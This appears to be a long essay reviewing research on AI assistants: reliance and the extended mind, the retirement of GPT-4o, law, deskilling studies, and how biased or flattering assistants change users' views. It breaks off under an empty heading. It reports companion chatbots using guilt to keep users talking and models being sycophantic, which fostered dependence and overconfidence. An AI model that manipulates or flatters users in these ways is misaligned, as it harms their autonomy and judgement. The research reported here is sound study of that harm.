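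Guido Cassinadri objects that the extended view has moral consequences only when combined with further assumptions. He also says we can treat a device as if it were part of someone's mind when deciding how to protect that person, without claiming that it really is. For example, a court deciding whether Otto can live alone should let him use his notebook during the assessment, because he will have it at home. The judge doesn't need a theory of where Otto's mind ends. Farina and Lavazza have replied that they still see moral reasons to prefer the extended view.

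Cassinadri has the better argument. A belief can have good effects without being true, and the extended view won't always have good effects. A student might claim that taking away her chatbot before an exam was like removing part of her brain. Ruth's employer might blame her for the assistant's mistakes on the grounds that her own mind made them. In both cases, we would have to decide what was fair before we knew whether to welcome the theory.

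Existing law also strongly protects people's access to things they merely rely on. Many countries restrict when a landlord can evict a tenant, or when an electricity company can disconnect someone who uses medical equipment at home. These protections don't depend on the flat or the electricity supply being part of the person. Ruth's reliance on her assistant could similarly justify notice before a major change and a chance to retrieve her work.

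Diaries and letters to a lawyer are private because of what they reveal and because people need to be able to write them freely. The same reasons apply to an assistant's memory. Reliance doesn't explain why a person's notes should be private, since people also rely on bus timetables, which are public. The extended mind thesis would matter most for someone who wanted privacy to be nearly absolute, as many people think it should be for unspoken thoughts.

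### Tools that work against their users

Philosophers usually discuss tools that help the people who use them. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, point out that relying on a tool also lets someone else exploit that reliance. They define scaffolding as anything external that changes the mental demands of a task. It is hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone who has some influence over how it works. A badly designed calendar isn't hostile just because a competitor profits from its user's missed appointments.

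Slot machines are their main example. On an early mechanical machine, players could watch the reels and estimate the odds fairly well. On later machines, a random number generator chooses the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 symbols, one of them a jackpot. A player would reasonably put the chance of three jackpots at 1 in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if the program chooses from 64 hidden positions for each reel, and only one leads to the jackpot symbol, the true chance is 1 in 262,144. The player uses the reels to judge whether to continue, and the casino profits from the mistake. The 1984 patent for this method said the aim was to make a machine that players would perceive as offering better odds than it did.

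Casinos have also tried to more directly influence a gambler's decision to stop. One system used a player's history to predict how much she could lose before quitting, and sent an employee with vouchers shortly before she reached that point. Valuable customers disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to subtler methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that this kind of manipulation is common outside one-to-one dealings. Someone who altered an underground map to mislead one passenger would have to change many copies and would probably gain nothing. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment and profits from anyone who enters. A phone app can do the same and can also adapt to each user.

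An AI assistant could be even more effective, because it knows what its user is working on and can talk to her. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied what popular companion apps did when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for example by making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. These tactics closely resemble the casino's vouchers, because they come when the user is deciding whether to stop, and the company benefits if she stays.

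Whether a tool is hostile depends on the task, so the same assistant could help Ruth analyse a river and also keep her talking long after she meant to go home. It also depends on her interests, which can be hard to establish, since someone who stays up late talking to a chatbot may be lonely or may be enjoying herself. But the definition has a practical advantage over the assault argument because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If a company trains a model on whatever keeps people talking, the result could be hostile even if every engineer meant well. The definition also doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis, as Timms and Spurrett say their claim isn't about the boundaries of minds.

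### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. When it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that this had disrupted their work. Others were grieving, and one told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Altman announced the next day that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and within a week it was a standard option for them again, though free users didn't get it back. Altman said that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

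In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some emotionally sensitive messages to another model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested and signed petitions, but OpenAI kept to the date. Business customers could still use the model in their own custom chatbots until 3 April.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and because retiring it would let the company concentrate on models most people used. It also said that users could adjust the warmth and style of newer models. But free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the percentage understates how popular it was among those who could. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. Bye and Kuhlmann put the number of people affected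 at about 800,000.

OpenAI also had safety reasons to intervene. GPT-4o had become overly flattering in April 2025, and several families had sued the company, claiming that the model had encouraged suicide or delusions. Those claims were unproven, and OpenAI didn't rely on them in its announcement. But a company that believes a model is harming some of its users has a good reason to withdraw it, even if others like it.

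Bye and Kuhlmann argue that anyone who disrupts an "active reasoning environment" owes its users a justification in proportion to what they lose. They say this holds even if the assistant only supports a person's thinking and isn't part of her mind. They also criticize how many people treated the complaints about GPT-4o as proof of unhealthy attachment instead of asking what users had lost.

By this standard, the August withdrawal was unjustified. Users had no notice and no chance to finish what they were doing, and OpenAI's quick reversal shows that it could have kept the model running. The second withdrawal was better, because OpenAI gave reasons and a date. But 15 days is short notice for someone halfway through writing a novel, and low usage is a weak reason for such a tight deadline. OpenAI could have charged more for the model or kept it running for a few more months.

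The standard is harder to apply when safety is the reason. Bye and Kuhlmann say that users are often uniquely able to judge whether an assistant supports their thinking or has made them dependent. That is plausible for someone who finds ordinary conversation exhausting and thinks better with a chatbot. But when a model flatters people, those it harms may rate it most highly. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that such harms are real and that researchers have no settled way to distinguish users who are helped from users who are harmed. A company can't always wait for such a method, so it should be able to act quickly on evidence of serious harm, provided it says that it is doing so.

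Bye and Kuhlmann propose that companies keep a public register of changes to their models and memory features, with the evidence behind each change. Users would control what an assistant retains, and could challenge a restriction and get an explanation. A register would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update without announcing it. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o, but they don't claim that people have a right to keep a model forever.

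### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies across industries, so it can cover an ordinary assistant. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

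A chatbot that manipulated a lonely person into spending his savings might well break this law, but a paid suggestion for a bottle of wine almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small. The intention economy could therefore consist almost entirely of legal acts that each have a trivial effect.

EU consumer law comes closest to what Bye and Kuhlmann want. Under a 2019 directive on digital services, a company can change a service beyond what is needed to keep it working only if the contract gives a valid reason and the company tells its customers clearly. If the change makes the service significantly worse for a customer, the company must give her reasonable notice, and she can cancel without charge. The directive doesn't require the company to keep the old version.

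Ruth's right to take her data with her is also limited. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, she can ask for the personal data she has provided in a machine-readable format. Regulators interpret this to include records of how she used the service, but not conclusions the company has drawn about her. So she could move her messages, but might not be able to move the assistant's conclusion that she prefers cautious wording. She could still ask to see that conclusion under a separate right of access. No rule requires another company to make its model use any of this data in the same way.

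New York and California require companies that offer AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical help, so it probably wouldn't cover Ruth's assistant. China prohibits companies from designing AI companions to create emotional dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major Chinese platforms responded by removing their companions, which cut millions of people off from the conversations they had built up. A law against dependence can cause the same sudden loss as a company's decision to retire a model.

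Laws on "mental privacy" mostly protect measurements of the brain and nerves. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it would cover brain readings from a headband that detects a user's anxiety but not a year of messages in which she describes it.

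Those messages have only the ordinary protection for personal data. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Carter and Palermos welcome the decision as a sign that judges are beginning to see phones as more than property. But if Ruth's notes are on a company's servers, a court can order the company to hand them over, so no one needs to search her phone.

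## What happens to people's own skills when help is always at hand?

When a company withdraws an AI assistant, the people who used it have to work without it. Some will be as capable as they were before they had it, some will have got worse, and some will never have learned to do the work at all. These cases differ in how much harm they do and in what it takes to detect them, though people tend to call them all deskilling.

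### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose Ruth checks 40 river gauges a day with her assistant and 15 without it. If she managed 15 before she had the assistant, she has lost nothing. She is slower without it, just as she sees less without her glasses. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a case in which AI gave non-technical consultants data science abilities that they lost when they no longer had the AI. The researchers who studied the consultants compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

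A student in Ruth's group who has the assistant interpret every chart of a river's flow might still be unable to read one a year after joining, because he never learned how. Ruth could read such charts long before the assistant came, so if she no longer can, she has lost a skill. Either of them might instead be able to read a difficult chart but give up after two minutes rather than twenty, because they have become used to immediate answers.

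| Effect | What a study would have to do |
|---|---|
| Doing worse when help is removed | Test the same people with the tool and then without it |
| Failing to learn | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the tool, then test everyone unaided |
| Losing a skill | Test competent people unaided, randomly assign them to work with or without the tool for months, then test them unaided again |
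| Giving up sooner | Measure how long people keep trying at unaided problems that they are able to solve |

Performance drops when any useful tool is removed, so a drop alone is not evidence of harm. People also forget things and get bored without AI, so to attribute these effects to the tool, researchers need a comparison group that never had it.

### Fifteen minutes of fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with people recruited online. One group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and could get the solution just by typing "answer?". Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone answered three more questions unaided. A control group worked through the same questions without AI. The session took about 15 minutes.

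| Experiment | People recruited (analysed) | Correct unaided: AI group | Correct unaided: control | Effect size (d) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 (305) | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 667 (585) | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 (168) | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is in standard deviations, like Hedges' g.

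The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, because people who couldn't add fractions could still copy the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept more weak students than the control group did.

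Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before introducing the AI. They then excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That is roughly one fewer correct answer for every six people. The gap remained when they looked only at people who had solved all three problems.

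The evidence that people gave up sooner is less consistent. In the second and largest experiment, the difference in skipped questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference was statistically significant in the reading experiment, but only about 20 answers were skipped in one group and two or three in the other. Liu and colleagues had also told participants that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so someone who skipped a fraction problem for a flat fee of $3.40 might well persist with a problem at work.

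Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI:

| Use of AI | Share of AI group | Correct unaided | Skipped | Change in correct answers since the easy fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

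People who took answers did worse than the control group, while people who took hints did about as well. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may not show cause and effect, so it doesn't establish that hints are harmless. The results for people who ignored the AI support this warning. They solved the problems alone, just as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their skills, so they were probably keener or better at mathematics to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. The test with easy fractions found no significant differences between the groups, but three easy questions would miss many differences in skill.

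*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

One simple explanation for these results is that the AI group got less practice. Liu and colleagues suggest two others. People who see a task finished in seconds may come to feel that doing it themselves takes too long, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out that they could have solved it. The experiments didn't test either of these ideas. They also didn't retest anyone the next day, so the effect may have worn off by then.

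### Learning mathematics and programming

School pupils have more to lose than adults who learned fractions decades ago. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During practice sessions, some students used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers and drew on teachers' notes about common mistakes. A control group had only books and notes.

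The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. But in the following exam, taken without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group.

The tutor therefore prevented most of the harm, but students learned no more with it than they would have from their books, even though their practice scores more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were working. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, which concerns primary schools, treats the experiment as a warning, because younger children may be even worse at judging what a chatbot tells them.

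Shen and Tamkin studied the same effect in adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower (d = 0.74) and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster.

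The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Missing that practice is a problem because people who supervise an AI's code need this skill most.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the programmers by how they had used the assistant:

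| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

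The group with the highest average was two people who started out much like the four who had AI write everything, but then asked questions until they understood the code. What people do after they get an answer may matter more than whether they ask for one. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the groups had only two to seven people each and people chose their own approach.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, adds that participants knew a quiz was coming. Programmers at work usually don't expect one, so they may make even less effort to learn. Shen and Tamkin also expect the loss to be greater with agents that do whole tasks, because people who use a chatbot at least have to think about what to ask. The study didn't include such agents, which are now common.

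In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people, who were working on their own computers, not to use AI during the final questions, so some may have used it. It is hard to say which group this would have favoured.

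Longer studies have had to rely on records of what people did. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of the material.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing practice improved more slowly. There was no such pattern among users who appeared on team lists for two leading contests that ban AI. The paper suggests that such contests select people who use AI to practise more effectively. But talented programmers might improve quickly however they use AI, and practice records can't separate the two explanations.

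### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

The best-known evidence that skills can fade when people use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors with an average of 28 years of experience at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021, and afterwards it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

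The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. If AI caused the whole decline, about one in 17 patients later examined without it had adenomas that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the decline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends over time, the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. The later patients were somewhat younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They didn't know why more than a third of the patients had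 come in, and the reason for a visit also affects what a doctor is likely to find.

The doctors' workload may also have increased, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The study includes 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from a similar period afterwards, some with AI and some without, all by the same doctors. Doctors found adenomas in fewer patients, but they found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination.

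Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found a more reassuring result in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
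|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise in the odds of finding a growth. The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. By the end, the less experienced doctors had over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

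A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in what doctors detected without AI, though it leaves the long-term effects no clearer. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary practice could also have made up for a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who expects to have the AI back tomorrow may search less carefully today without having lost any skill. That would still be bad for today's patients, but a lapse of attention is easier to correct than a lost skill.

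### The essay study

A preprint from MIT, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), became much more famous than any of these studies. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools, while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the former ChatGPT users remained less engaged, and called the accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

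Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study by Kosmyna and colleagues was too small for the number of comparisons it made. They calculate that it needed about 159 people. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, and it is unclear how fully they corrected for this. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50 "significant" results even if AI had no effect.

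They also found that the preprint contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group appeared to have more significant connections than the group without tools. Weaker connections could also reflect a different strategy or lower motivation, not necessarily less thinking.

The trouble people had quoting their essays is the easiest result to believe, but people simply remember less of an essay they didn't write. Ruth would have trouble quoting a report that a colleague wrote for her, and nobody would conclude that her memory was failing. The study gives some evidence that people were less involved in their essays when ChatGPT helped, but very little that they became worse at writing or thinking.

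Some software researchers now also use "cognitive debt" to mean a team's declining understanding of its own program, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains. Understanding can decline this way even if every member remains an excellent programmer, and no test of individual skill would detect it.

### Asking people whether they depend on AI

Questionnaires are a cheaper way to study dependence than experiments. Many adapt the symptoms of addiction, such as cravings and failed attempts to stop, but these symptoms are a poor fit for someone who uses AI all day because her job requires it. For the LLM-D12 scale, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 statements about large language models and gave them to 526 people in the UK. They used half of the responses to find which statements people tended to answer similarly and the other half to check the result.

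The statements formed two groups of six. One group measures instrumental dependence, which is reliance on a model for decisions and mental work. The other measures relationship dependence, which is a tendency to treat the model as a companion or as something with feelings. Ruth would probably score high on the first and low on the second, while someone who grieved for GPT-4o but never used it for work might show the opposite pattern. If the two scores were combined, they could look alike, even though Ruth mainly needs a backup for her work and the other person may need company. Yankouskaya and colleagues don't treat a high score as proof that something is wrong.

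A questionnaire can show how much people feel they rely on AI, but not what they could do without it. Someone who always has the assistant available has no recent experience of working without it to judge from. The programmers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and people may misjudge their skills just as badly. A high reliance score could come from a beginner who has learned nothing or from an expert who has sensibly handed over a boring task.

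People are better at reporting what they have just done. Of the 37 people who told Liu and colleagues they hadn't used the AI, 84 per cent had never sent it a message. Researchers can also observe dependence directly, for example by seeing whether people accept money to work without AI for a week. The programmers who withheld tasks from METR's second trial in effect turned down such an offer.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility that students who hand over mental work to AI get worse at it, so they need AI more and practise even less. Its survey can't show this, because it was taken at one point in time and weak students may simply use more AI. The survey did find that older and more experienced students weren't noticeably more careful, which counts against the hope that people will grow out of bad habits by themselves.

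### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Earlier tools also replaced skills, and people don't miss all of them. Engineers no longer learn to use a slide rule, and hardly anyone works out square roots by hand. Hembree and Dessart (1986) reviewed 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside normal lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, though many teachers had expected calculators to ruin arithmetic. The exception was fourth graders, who are about nine and still learning arithmetic; heavy use seemed to harm their skills.

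Search engines raised similar fears about memory. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow and colleagues had people type trivia into a computer, and those who expected the computer to save it remembered less. Other researchers later failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper. Even if the effect is real, relying on the computer may be a reasonable way to use a limited memory, provided the saved facts stay available.

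In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument for medicine and prefer the term "skill reallocation". They say a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can pay more attention to seeing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about any that are found. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues reply that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying, and describe their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

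The reallocation argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that people get better at something else. The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors made better decisions about the growths they found. Doctors can also use the saved time to do more examinations per day, which benefits patients on the waiting list but doesn't build anyone's skill.

Calculators are also an imperfect comparison. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the answer. The essay study is weak evidence that this difference matters. People who used a search engine still had to write their essays themselves, and they could quote from them as well as people who used no tools.

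Some skills matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can always add fractions for her. Other skills are worth keeping because people need them to notice when the AI is wrong. Ruth could safely forget how to format a chart, but if she forgot what a flood looks like in raw data, she might not notice that her software was deleting it.

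### What evidence would decide it?

No randomised trial seems to have followed people's unaided skills through a year or more of everyday AI use. Liu and colleagues mention a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still performed worse later, so the harm can outlast the session. But those students were learning the material for the first time, and the trial doesn't show whether experts lose what they already know.

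*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the usage records that companies already collect can't show whether people are acquiring new skills. The records cover millions of people, but they show people applying skills they already have, with AI's help. Controlled experiments can show whether people are learning, but only for small groups and short periods. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many such studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. That is weak evidence against a harm that builds up steadily, because few students in experiments use AI for as long as people do at work.

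A better study would test people unaided before they got AI, at the end of the year and again a few weeks later, and would include a comparison group over the same period. If adenoma detection fell from 28 to 22 per cent in clinics that introduced AI, and from 28 to 26 per cent in clinics that didn't, AI would account for about 4 of the 6 points. The study would also measure what people are supposed to learn with the time they save, and how quickly they recover a lost skill with practice. If Ruth needs only an afternoon to get used to raw data again, the loss matters little except during an emergency.

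Such a trial gets harder to run as AI spreads, because people assigned to work without it may refuse or cheat, as they did in METR's second trial and Shen and Tamkin's pilots. It would be easier in an organisation that hasn't introduced AI yet. A school district that planned to buy an AI tutor could give it to a randomly chosen half of its schools in the first year and the rest in the second, and have every pupil sit the same supervised exam before the second year starts.

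## Can constant exchange change what a person believes and wants?

An assistant that remembers Ruth's projects also picks up her opinions, and she reads its answers all day. If it repeats her opinions to her in slightly stronger form, a small mistake can grow even if the company that runs the assistant doesn't want to manipulate her.

### How a small bias can grow

A simple model shows how this could happen. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the records show that floods on a river have become 10 per cent more common, but Ruth thinks the figure is 12 per cent, so she is 2 points too high. The assistant returns her error 25 per cent stronger, at 2.5 points. She moves a fifth of the way towards it, from 2 to 2.1. Each exchange multiplies her error by:

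1 + 0.2 × (1.25 − 1) = 1.05

At 5 per cent per exchange, the error doubles in about 14 exchanges.

Ruth also reads papers and talks to colleagues. If these sources remove a share c of her error after each exchange, each round multiplies the error by 1.05 × (1 − c), and the error stops growing once c reaches about 4.8 per cent.

| Share of error removed after each exchange | Error after 14 exchanges | Error after 50 exchanges |
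|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 points | 22.9 points |
| 3% | 2.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 4.8% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |

How often Ruth talks to the assistant and to her colleagues also matters. If she has ten exchanges with the assistant for every conversation with a colleague, her error grows by 63 per cent between those conversations, and the colleague has to remove 39 per cent of the larger error to bring it back to its earlier size. So constant use can be riskier than occasional use even if no single answer is more biased.

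The loop can also reduce her error. An assistant that returned the error 25 per cent weaker would shrink it by 5 per cent each time. If the assistant has a fixed opinion, she will drift towards it and stop when she gets there. Researchers have tested both opinionated assistants and agreeable ones.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences and followed a hidden instruction to argue for one side.

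People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good for society, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, though some may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. The assistant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on the post, but less than it affected those who rushed.

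In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, called its suggestions unbalanced.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant gave suggestions favouring testing ended up more favourable to it than people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the same arguments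 before writing had a weaker effect. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the other experiment, the researchers had asked people weeks earlier for their opinions on topics including the death penalty and fracking, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias beforehand didn't help, and neither did telling them afterwards.

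Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking at each point. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then judged the suggested idea instead of finishing their own, and built on it if they agreed. They felt fully in control because they could edit anything. A warning about bias may not help much, since a writer watching for it will still accept suggestions that seem right to her.

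Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that people tended to write about topics the assistant had suggested, even not counting text they had accepted directly. But the assistant was continuing what people had typed, so it probably suggested some topics they were about to reach anyway. The experiments with control groups are better evidence that the assistant changed what people wrote.

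These studies measured attitudes soon after one short essay, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts for a month or grows with daily use. The researchers made their assistants unusually one-sided to see the effect clearly. An ordinary assistant would probably move people less on any one topic, but people would use it for far more topics.

### When people train an AI and the AI trains people

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the loop more directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

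The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, a bias of 15 points, compared with 3 points in the answers it was trained on. A new group of people first judged faces without the program and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 groups of faces, and after each judgement they saw the program's answer and could change their own. By the last block of trials, they were answering "more sad" 61 per cent of the time before they saw the program's answer.

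People who learned from other people's answers didn't amplify the bias this way. When the researchers told participants that the program was a person, the bias grew by a smaller amount, so part of the effect came from how people regard AI.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt, it kept the tilt at 3 points, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every group sad. The random answers contained no other pattern to learn, so the tilt was the program's best guide to the next answer. If assistants behave similarly, Ruth should worry more about judgements on which experts disagree than about measured river levels.

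Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements. Nobody retrained the biased program on the judgements of the people it had influenced, so this experiment shows one pass through the loop, not the repeated growth in the model above.

Some of an AI's influence can last after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI, then did the task without it and kept making its mistakes. But the second task came soon after the first, and the participants had no medical training that might have corrected them.

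### Assistants that agree too much

An agreeable assistant strengthens the views people already hold. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and thought them unbiased.

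This fits the model's assumption that a returned opinion can strengthen the original, but the conversations were too brief to show whether the effect compounds. Someone who moves half a point in the first conversation might barely move in the tenth.

An AI's agreement can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on users' ratings therefore risks making it more agreeable, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

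### When everyone uses the same assistant

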